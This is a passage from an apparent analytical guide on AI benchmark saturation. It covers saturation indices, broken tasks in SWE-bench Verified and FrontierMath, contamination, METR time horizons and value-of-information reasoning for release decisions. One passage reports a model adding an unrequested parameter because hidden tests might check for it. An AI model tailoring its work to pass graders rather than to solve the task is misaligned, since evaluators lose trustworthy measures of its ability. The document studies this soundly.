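| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

The gap between the first and fifth models on LiveCodeBench still exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the published index puts the benchmark in the "high" saturation category. The full-size index makes the opposite error by putting MATH-500 in the "low" category, even though the gap there is small enough to be chance. The categories suit neither version of the index well, and a team learns more from the last column than from either index.

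Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results. When they switched from the square root to the full number of tasks, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Using the top three models instead of the top five also gave a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how crowded the top of the leaderboard is, but a poor basis for saying that a particular benchmark is saturated.

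The square root is also a harsh discount. It would count the 9,622 questions of DROP, the reading test from the previous section, as 98, although they are about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. The formula also leaves out the precision gained by giving all the models the same tasks. On the other hand, public leaderboards often combine results from different prompts and tools, which adds noise that no sampling formula includes. Some discount is sensible, but the study does not show that the square root is the right one.

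A bigger problem is that the index doesn't measure how close scores are to the benchmark's ceiling. It is based on the best score so far instead, so the top models always count as close. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe the benchmark as stagnated. When they collected their data, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.88 for 198 questions. The best score has since risen by almost nine points.

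The index can also be low when a benchmark has almost no room left for improvement. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In OpenAI's September results, Astra scored 97.6% and the other four models scored between 73.2% and 87.8%. For these scores on 41 private problems, the index is about 0.18, which counts as low saturation, even though Astra had only one problem left to solve.

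### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

To see which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual benchmarks, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each of the final 60 benchmarks.

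The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks and 0.9 or higher for 14. The slides summarise this as about 48% showing high or very high saturation. The index does not test for a ceiling, so some of those 29 are stagnated, as LiveBench is. The count also depends on the formula's use of the square root of the number of tasks. If the formula used the full number, a benchmark with a dozen or more tasks could reach 0.7 only if its published index were above 0.9, so at most 14 of the 60 would remain. The study shows that crowding at the top is common, but the figure of "nearly half" depends as much on the formula as on the benchmarks.

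Akhtar and colleagues call age one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, but comparing benchmarks by age alone gives this only weak support. They found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that also included test size, popularity, answer format and other properties. That regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but a model with so many predictors can fit 60 benchmarks closely without predicting new ones well.

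Age plausibly matters, because developers have had longer to train towards an old benchmark and models improve in general. But the study compares benchmarks of different ages at one point in time rather than following each one from its release, so it can't show how long a new benchmark is likely to last. Old leaderboards are also less likely to include the newest models, which could make an old benchmark look more or less crowded than it is.

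The other main predictor was test size, with larger benchmarks showing less saturation. This is partly because the formula includes the number of tasks. If the benchmark in the worked example had 4,000 tasks instead of 1,000, the same scores of 95% and 93% would give an index of 0.80 instead of 0.89. Extra tasks also don't add headroom if every model passes them.

The abstract also credits expert curation, meaning that specialists wrote or selected the tasks, with slowing saturation. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and the paper names ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as two that had lasted. The evidence is thin, though. MATH-500 is also expert-curated, and its top five scores are within a point of each other. Since the study, models have reached about 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89% and 95% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. Expert curation may have delayed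 saturation, but for ARC-AGI the delay was short once models began to improve.

Several popular defences against saturation made no clear difference. The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices were about as saturated as the 31 with free-form answers. The two groups were similar in age, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons. Benchmarks in several languages looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Frequently cited benchmarks looked more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for age.

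Most surprisingly, private test sets, whose questions developers cannot see, gave no measurable protection against saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the share of saturated benchmarks, from 50% to 25%, a group of four would still have about a 26% chance of containing two or more saturated ones, which would look like no effect. Akhtar and colleagues are right that privacy does not guarantee that a benchmark will last, since a private test also saturates when models improve. But their data cannot show that privacy is useless, and there are good reasons to keep test answers out of training data.

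### When the grader sets the ceiling

Scores may also stop rising because the remaining unsolved tasks are broken. The top models then cluster below 100%, and evaluators can easily mistake this for the limit of the models' ability or for a sign that the last few tasks are very hard.

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of coding agents, is an example of this. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the unfixed code, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and discard the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that OpenAI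 wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had not asked for. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

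The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 had trouble with, which are the ones most likely to be broken. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record of 80.9% would then leave less than three points of possible improvement, rather than the apparent 19.

That ceiling is only approximate, because models can sometimes pass broken tasks. A model may guess the name that the tests require, or the solution may have been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's progress in the previous six months.

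OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

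If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. Models scored higher partly because some faulty tests are too lenient and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. About 25% of the tasks had other faults, and if all of those were impossible, the ceiling would be near 75%. Models scored above that too, so they must have passed some of the tasks whose instructions or tests were wrong. A team therefore cannot find the true ceiling by subtracting the broken tasks. It has to repair or remove them and score the models again.

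Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem, even though their answers are easier to check. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) estimated how many of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers that generation of models could ever solve. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then ran ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each, without success. Combining the results of all the models it had tested, it estimated the limit at 70%. If no more than 10% of the problems had errors, as it assumed, then at least 20% were too hard for those models.

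The errors turned out to be much more common. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original set. Models may already have solved some of these, but many that had looked too hard could have had the wrong answer in the key. The 100 extra runs could not have revealed this, because a model fails a flawed problem just as reliably as one beyond its ability.

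According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting the faulty problems raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. Errors in the tasks may therefore do little harm if a team only wants to know which model is best, but they matter much more if it wants to know how much headroom is left or whether a model has reached a fixed level.

### When models have seen the answers

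Contamination means that test tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. It can push scores to the ceiling before models have the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers train on much of the same public material, so several models may also have memorized the same tasks, which brings their scores closer together.

SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its tasks and their solutions come from popular public projects. OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. One task could be passed only with a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1, and the model added it because hidden tests might check for it.

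To see how widespread this was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw memorised information out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini could recite part of a task's description and solution, including line numbers, from the task's identification number alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve the tasks they had seen.

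A more direct way to estimate the effect is to compare a model's scores on two sets of tasks, those its developer could have trained on and those the developer has never had. FrontierMath allows this because OpenAI, which funded it, has the solutions to only some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

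This is only partly reassuring, because Epoch AI had held back the solutions to just 53 problems in the easier tiers. With so few problems, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a benefit of five or ten points from contamination would probably go unnoticed. A team that wants to use this check later should choose the number of tasks to hold back when it builds the evaluation.

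New tasks can serve the same purpose, as the recent version of ExploitBench did, but the scores are directly comparable only if the new tasks are as hard as the old ones. Astra's 61-point drop may reflect both the loss of remembered answers and harder tasks, and OpenAI's previous model also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%. One way to separate the two effects is to test an older model whose training ended before either set of tasks existed. If it does equally well on both sets, they are probably similar in difficulty, and a drop in the newer model's score is more likely due to contamination.

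### What to check before calling an evaluation saturated

The easiest check is whether the top models are really tied. The repeated runs and task-by-task comparison from the previous section may reveal a difference between two models whose leaderboard scores look identical. If so, the evaluation still works, and the team needs to replace it only if it expects a much stronger model soon.

If the models are tied, someone should read the failures. When the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, there are only 50 to read. Statistical methods and AI models can narrow the search on larger sets. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) tested a method for flagging suspicious questions on nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. Reviewers should also read a sample of the passes, because tests that are too lenient won't show up among the failures. If most of the failures are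 caused by the grader, the models may be at the true ceiling even with a score of 80%. If most are real mistakes, the models still have room to improve and the evaluation has stagnated.

Stagnant scores on an evaluation are a reason to re-examine elicitation. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, in which Astra scored 63% with one program connecting it to the test and 99% with another. OpenAI says its version changed two settings to match real use more closely and did not target the benchmark. A team that saw only the lower score would have thought there was plenty of headroom, and might have planned its next evaluation around a weakness that came from the settings.

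Before concluding from high scores that models have mastered a capability, the team should try them on a few dozen new tasks of similar difficulty. So few tasks can reveal only a large drop in scores, but a smaller drop would not change the conclusion. This check matters most for dangerous capabilities and for official rules that name particular benchmarks. Akhtar and Reuel warn that the lists of benchmarks in such rules are hard to update, and that saturation on a benchmark with known faults can make people think a question about a capability has been settled.

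The overall score can also hide a gap. A model that scores 95% may fail one task in 20 at random, or it may pass 19 kinds of task every time and always fail the twentieth. In the second case, models may all tie on the overall score even though none of them can do that kind of task. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting results by sub-skill for this reason. If the failures fall into one group and the tasks in it are sound, that group is the part of the evaluation still worth running.

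## What to do with a saturated evaluation

Once a team has confirmed that an evaluation is saturated, it can add harder tasks, get more information from the existing tasks, replace the evaluation with a different kind of measurement, or retire it. These options differ in the resources they require and in how much of the earlier work stays useful.

| Option | Main cost | What the team keeps | Main risk |
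|---|---|---|---|
| Add harder tasks | Expert time to write, check and baseline them | The unit of measurement and most of the old tasks | Models soon catch up |
| Get more from existing tasks | Analysis, and access to full transcripts | The tasks, graders and past runs | The method fails on a new kind of model |
| Replace the test | A new design, often with paid participants | The original question, but not the old scale | Early results are too noisy to use |
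| Retire it | One last round of runs to link it to its successor | The historical record | Nothing covers the capability for a while |

### Adding harder tasks

METR's time-horizon suite shows that adding harder tasks can make estimates for the best models more precise, but that this benefit can disappear quickly. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The old suite put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 4.4 times that estimate. The new suite put it at 5 hours 20 minutes, with the upper end at 2.3 times the estimate.

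Within a month, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to set an upper limit. Lee reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the upper end was again more than five times the estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, a little over three months after the expansion, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model with a horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

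The new tasks also changed the trend. On the old suite, the horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days, and on the new one every 131 days. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. At the same time, METR had switched to different software for running the tasks, so it ran three models on the new suite with both programs. The results were almost identical (116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3, for example), which suggests that the new tasks were the main cause of the changes.

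METR concluded that the tasks it added probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. A team can reduce this problem by writing down, before adding tasks, which kinds the suite should represent and in what proportions. Otherwise, the new mix of tasks may account for some of what looks like faster progress.

Some people at METR doubted that another extension would work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member pointed out that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The staff member argued that after ten more months of progress, agents would be unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks, and the evaluation team might struggle to write similar software tasks that were hard enough.

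METR published its next extension on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. For instance, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has therefore added different kinds of tasks as well as longer ones, and some of the headroom it found is in work that a program cannot easily grade.

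### Why estimates near the ceiling are unreliable

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results. The curve gives the probability P that the model passes a task that takes a person time t:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the formula from item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model passes most short tasks and fails most long ones, results on both sides of h determine its estimated value. If the model passes nearly everything, few results lie beyond h, so the estimate depends on the slope of the curve through the easier tasks.

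Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks. By the formula, its 50% horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours if β is 1 and 14.5 hours if β is 0.7. The predicted success rates on 15-minute tasks are 97% and 94%, respectively. A few extra failures on easy tasks can therefore nearly double the estimated horizon.

In a March 2026 analysis, METR showed that this happens with real data. It altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could now be steeper. METR had also just corrected a fitting mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

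METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates for most other models varied less. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used a single slope for all models. Other teams with few hard tasks could also use a single slope, since a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

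The choice of tasks affects the estimate even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few tasks about optimizing machine learning code. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on others of this type, so METR thinks the scores are genuine.

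The length of a task is also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. METR is most likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

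Other corrections raise the estimates instead. METR bases a task's length on successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so the published figures may not be too high overall. METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. Its suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Better statistics can describe that uncertainty, but METR needs more long tasks to reduce it much.

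### How long harder tasks last

A team can estimate the useful life of an extended suite before paying for it:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(highest measurable horizon / current horizon)

A suite can only measure time horizons shorter than its longest task, because it needs tasks that the model usually fails. METR had tasks of more than 20 hours but stopped trusting its measurements at 16 hours.

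METR's January figures show time horizons doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The midpoint is 110 days. If the new tasks can measure horizons 16 times as long as the best current model's, there is room for four doublings, which take about 14 months at the midpoint rate. Models keep improving while the team builds the tasks, so if that takes nine months, only about five months of useful life remain when the tasks are ready. With the faster doubling time, less than three months remain, and with the slower one, about eight.

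Longer tasks get steadily less cost-effective. If a model's time horizon is already 16 hours, sixteenfold headroom means measuring horizons of up to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one 256-hour human baseline costs $12,800. Two baselines for each of 20 tasks would cost $512,000, roughly four times the cost of all the baselines in the original study. Going from 16 to 32 hours adds $800 to the price of a baseline, and going from 128 to 256 hours adds $6,400, but each step extends the evaluation's useful life by the same 3.6 months. Finishing the work 3.6 months earlier would add as much useful time, so a team should consider releasing tasks in batches as they pass their checks.

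METR's experience provides a check on the formula. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes was a third of the 16-hour limit, which left room for about 1.6 doublings. The formula predicts that this room would last 207 days at the slower rate and about 140 at the faster one. METR published its first result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025 and its warning about the 16-hour limit on 8 May 2026, 140 days later. The close match is partly luck, since publication dates depend on how busy the staff are, but the formula gives a sensible planning figure.

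The main assumption behind adding longer tasks is that every doubling of task length is equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time, while outside that range it rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past this range, but nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again among tasks that take weeks. If it does, a team could spend heavily on longer tasks that models pass almost as soon as they can do the shorter ones.

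FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to saturated in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The leading models had solved only two or three problems, so one lucky answer could change their ranking. The test became much more informative as scores moved towards the middle of the range, which GPT-5.4 Pro reached earlier in 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

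If the top score had followed a smooth S-shaped curve between those dates, it would have spent only about six months between 20% and 80%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes more generally that models now pass through the informative middle of a benchmark's range very quickly. Part of the rise on Tier 4 came from Epoch AI's corrections to faulty problems, so the models improved somewhat more slowly than the scores suggest.

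Almost every model failed Tier 4 in July 2025, but a team that rejected it for that reason would have missed the months when it was most useful. When models are improving this fast and a test takes most of a year to build, the right starting difficulty is nearly impossible for current models. The team will then have few successful runs to show that the tasks work, so it has to check especially carefully that they can be solved.

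### Getting more from existing tasks

Before building harder tasks, a team can require a higher success rate on the ones it has. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, made this argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after people said that Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart. He accepted that Mythos could do nearly all of METR's tasks at the 50% success level, but he called that level arbitrary and said that plenty of headroom remains at 80%, and more at 95%. He also argued that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, so a chart of 50% success leaves out what users most need to know.

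METR's figures support his point about headroom. In the March analysis, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. If the suite can also measure 80% horizons up to about 16 hours, it has room for almost four more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would stay useful for more than another year without new tasks.

The 80% figures are less certain, though. METR found that the choice of curve changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two, compared with 1.5 for the 50% horizon. Errors in task lengths also tend to push the 80% horizon down, because failing a long task whose length was underestimated looks like failing an easy one. A team that switches to a stricter standard has more room to measure improvement but needs cleaner data.

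These difficulties are much worse at a 99% success rate, a level METR does not report. METR says it would need many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to baseline reliably. The results would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a team would need to test it on 299 independent tasks of similar difficulty without it failing any. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths, and three broken tasks among 299 would make a perfect model appear only about 99% reliable.

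METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Marcus is right that nobody has the data to confirm this. The practical compromise is to report the 80% horizon alongside the 50% one and to measure very high reliability separately, using many cheap, carefully checked tasks from the kind of work where such reliability matters.

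A model with a 50% success rate may also pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. In METR's example, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the headroom Marcus describes may therefore consist of particular tasks that a model cannot do at all, and these are worth studying one by one.

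A team can also look at how models solve the tasks they pass. Two models may get the right answer, one directly and the other after several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper from researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tests whether such differences predict how well models will do on harder tasks.

The researchers recreated saturation with past models. They took tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity and grouped models by the half-year of their release. If the three best models from one half-year all solved a task, they treated it as saturated for the next half-year's models. They tried to predict the ability of these newer models using only transcripts of them solving saturated tasks, and checked the predictions against the models' results on the harder tasks.

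The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and picks the one that shows greater ability. The researchers placed new models on the same scale as older ones of known ability by having the judge compare their transcripts. Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, 5.3 times lower than when predicting from scores alone, so the typical error in ability was about 2.3 times smaller. Scoring each transcript on its own, comparing numerical summaries of the text, and using simple features such as length were all much less accurate, and none predicted ability significantly better than scores alone.

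The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works. Every model had solved all the tasks in view, so their scores could not distinguish them, and the baseline estimated each new model's ability as the average for the previous half-year's models. Most evaluators would expect new models to be better than that. Still, methods based on features such as answer length and polish did much worse, so the judge was responding to more than those features.

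When the researchers repeated the test on earlier models, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods in mathematics and science. It also underestimated the ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The judge had learned to recognize ability from the transcripts of older models, and the new ones worked differently. Teams most need warning of a jump in ability when a new kind of model appears, so it would be unwise to rely on this method alone for a safety decision.

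Limited access to transcripts is another obstacle. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models often withhold that reasoning, so after reasoning models appeared, the study mainly used models with public weights. The method therefore suits developers, who can read full transcripts, better than outside evaluators. It also requires reference models whose ability on harder tasks is already known. Evaluators can use it during the months it takes to build new tasks, but it doesn't replace those tasks.

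### Replacing the test

Evaluators can avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring how much a model improves something. METR's expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes, compares the cost of achieving the same improvement with an AI and with a person, including labour, computing and the cost of running the AI. The horizon is the budget at which both do equally well. Above it, the person becomes the cheaper choice.

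METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements since May 2024, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to speed up one of the fastest versions. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

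This test has no pass mark, so it has far more headroom than METR's older tasks. For now, though, gains of 1% are hard to tell apart from random variation. The estimate of what the same gains cost with human labor is also uncertain. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If the true cost is much higher, the AI models compare better with people than the results suggest.

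Another approach is to measure how much AI helps people. METR did this by timing software developers with and without AI, but its *Progress Report* says the method is now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out work they expected AI to speed up, so the study probably underestimated the benefit. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

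METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids part of this problem. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

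Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the work that AI would help with most, and nobody had to work without AI. But a single task shows little about the rest of AI research, and the speed-up compares two models instead of measuring the total benefit of using AI. Testing each new model also requires skilled people who have not already learned the task. At $150 an hour, 20 participants would cost $24,000 for each model. A team can rerun an automated suite much more often.

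### Finding experts to write and grade harder tasks

Adding tasks to the test or replacing it requires people who know more about the work than the models do, and such people are becoming harder to find. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks become more expensive to create as models improve. GPQA, a set of science questions that models have since nearly saturated, cost on the order of $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024.

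Because of this shortage, the share of tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times fell from 43% (six of 14) in METR's original suite to 16% in the expanded one. Task lengths are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, where precision matters most.

The people METR hires for baselines have about five years of relevant experience on average. That may be enough for programming tasks that take a day, but a task that takes a leading researcher several weeks requires two people of similar skill, one to attempt it and one to judge the result. Many of the people who could do this for AI research already work for AI developers, so an independent team has to compete for their time.

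Grading open-ended work also takes an expert's time for every new model, whereas an automatic grader only has to be built once. With 50 tasks, six runs of each and half an hour per result, one model takes 150 hours to grade. Ten models a year would take 1,500 hours, most of one person's working time. In the speedrun, METR relied on the project's maintainer, one of the few people who could have judged the models' ideas. The maintainer judged that about 70% of them could in principle be used but that many were not very original.

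Automatic grading would be cheaper, but its results can differ from those of human graders. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it. Language models could do some of the grading, but they score philosophical arguments poorly, which suggests that they are least reliable where expert judgment matters most. A team with little expert time should use automatic graders wherever the answer can be checked and save its experts for the rest. The experts can also check a sample of a language model's grades to see how far to trust them.

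Some developers have asked experts directly what a model can do. According to the same post on running out of benchmarks, researchers judged that Claude could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Asking experts is quick and accounts for parts of the job that no task suite includes. But outsiders cannot repeat it, and the answer depends on who is asked and what they have seen the model do.

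### Retiring an evaluation

Retiring an evaluation frees the staff who would otherwise spend one to two weeks on it for every new model. A saturated suite may still be useful for small or cheap models that have not reached its ceiling, and a few of its easy tasks can serve as controls. Evaluators can drop most of the other tasks once another test covers the capability.

The team should first connect the old results to the new ones. Epoch AI does this across benchmarks by putting all the scores on one scale, using models that have been tested on several of the benchmarks. The trend can then continue after any single benchmark stops being useful. The same method works for one team's old and new suites if enough models have been tested on both.

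A team should start building a replacement while the current evaluation still works, and run both on the same models for a time. A model that passes every old task and half of the new ones shows that the new suite is harder, but not by how much. Measuring the difference requires models that score in the middle range on both, and few do once the old suite is saturated. Older models could fill the gap, but some may no longer be available, which is partly why METR had to use old estimates for the earliest part of its trend. The team should also keep the full transcripts in case someone finds a better way to analyze them.

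## Decision relevance: when a result could change a choice

Replacing a saturated evaluation may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a precise score alone does not justify that expense. An evaluation has decision relevance if at least one of its possible results would lead someone to act differently. For example, a developer might add safeguards, a company might buy a different model, or a regulator might demand more tests.

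### The value of information

Decision theorists put a number on this with the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the measure to work by Robert Schlaifer, Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard between 1959 and 1967. For a decision-maker who wants the highest average payoff, it is:

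value = E[ max over a of E(payoff of a | result) ] − max over a of E(payoff of a)

Here a is an action the decision-maker could take, and E is an average weighted by probability. The second term is the highest expected payoff of any action, given what the decision-maker knows today. The first term is the average of the highest expected payoffs after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Each of those payoffs is based on the probabilities the decision-maker would hold after seeing that result.

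Before costs, the value of an evaluation can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the result.

Howard explained why the payoffs matter in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information using only probabilities, so, as Howard pointed out, it treats losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper as equally informative if they are equally likely. Fisher information, the measure used earlier for matching tasks to models, also doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the answer.

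In Howard's main example, a firm bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of the rivals' lowest bid is twice as wide as the range of the firm's costs, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because a firm that knows the bid can decide whether to win the contract. For the same reason, the capability a team is most unsure about is not always the one most worth testing.

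### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Plain release pays 10 points if the model is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. Release with safeguards pays 6 either way, because the safeguards prevent the harm but make the model less useful. Without a test, the expected payoffs are:

plain release = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11

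release with safeguards = 6

The developer should use safeguards. It would prefer plain release only if the chance of danger were below about 1.9%, the point at which 10 − 210p equals 6.

Now suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. It will clear this model with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After a clear result, the chance of danger is 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%, so plain release becomes the better choice, with an expected payoff of 7.44. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 50%, and the developer keeps the safeguards. The value of the test is therefore:

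0.82 × 7.44 + 0.18 × 6 − 6 = 1.18

A perfect test would allow plain release of every safe model and be worth 3.6. No test can be worth more, so the developer can reject any proposal that costs more than 3.6 without estimating the test's accuracy. The table compares five tests for the same decision.

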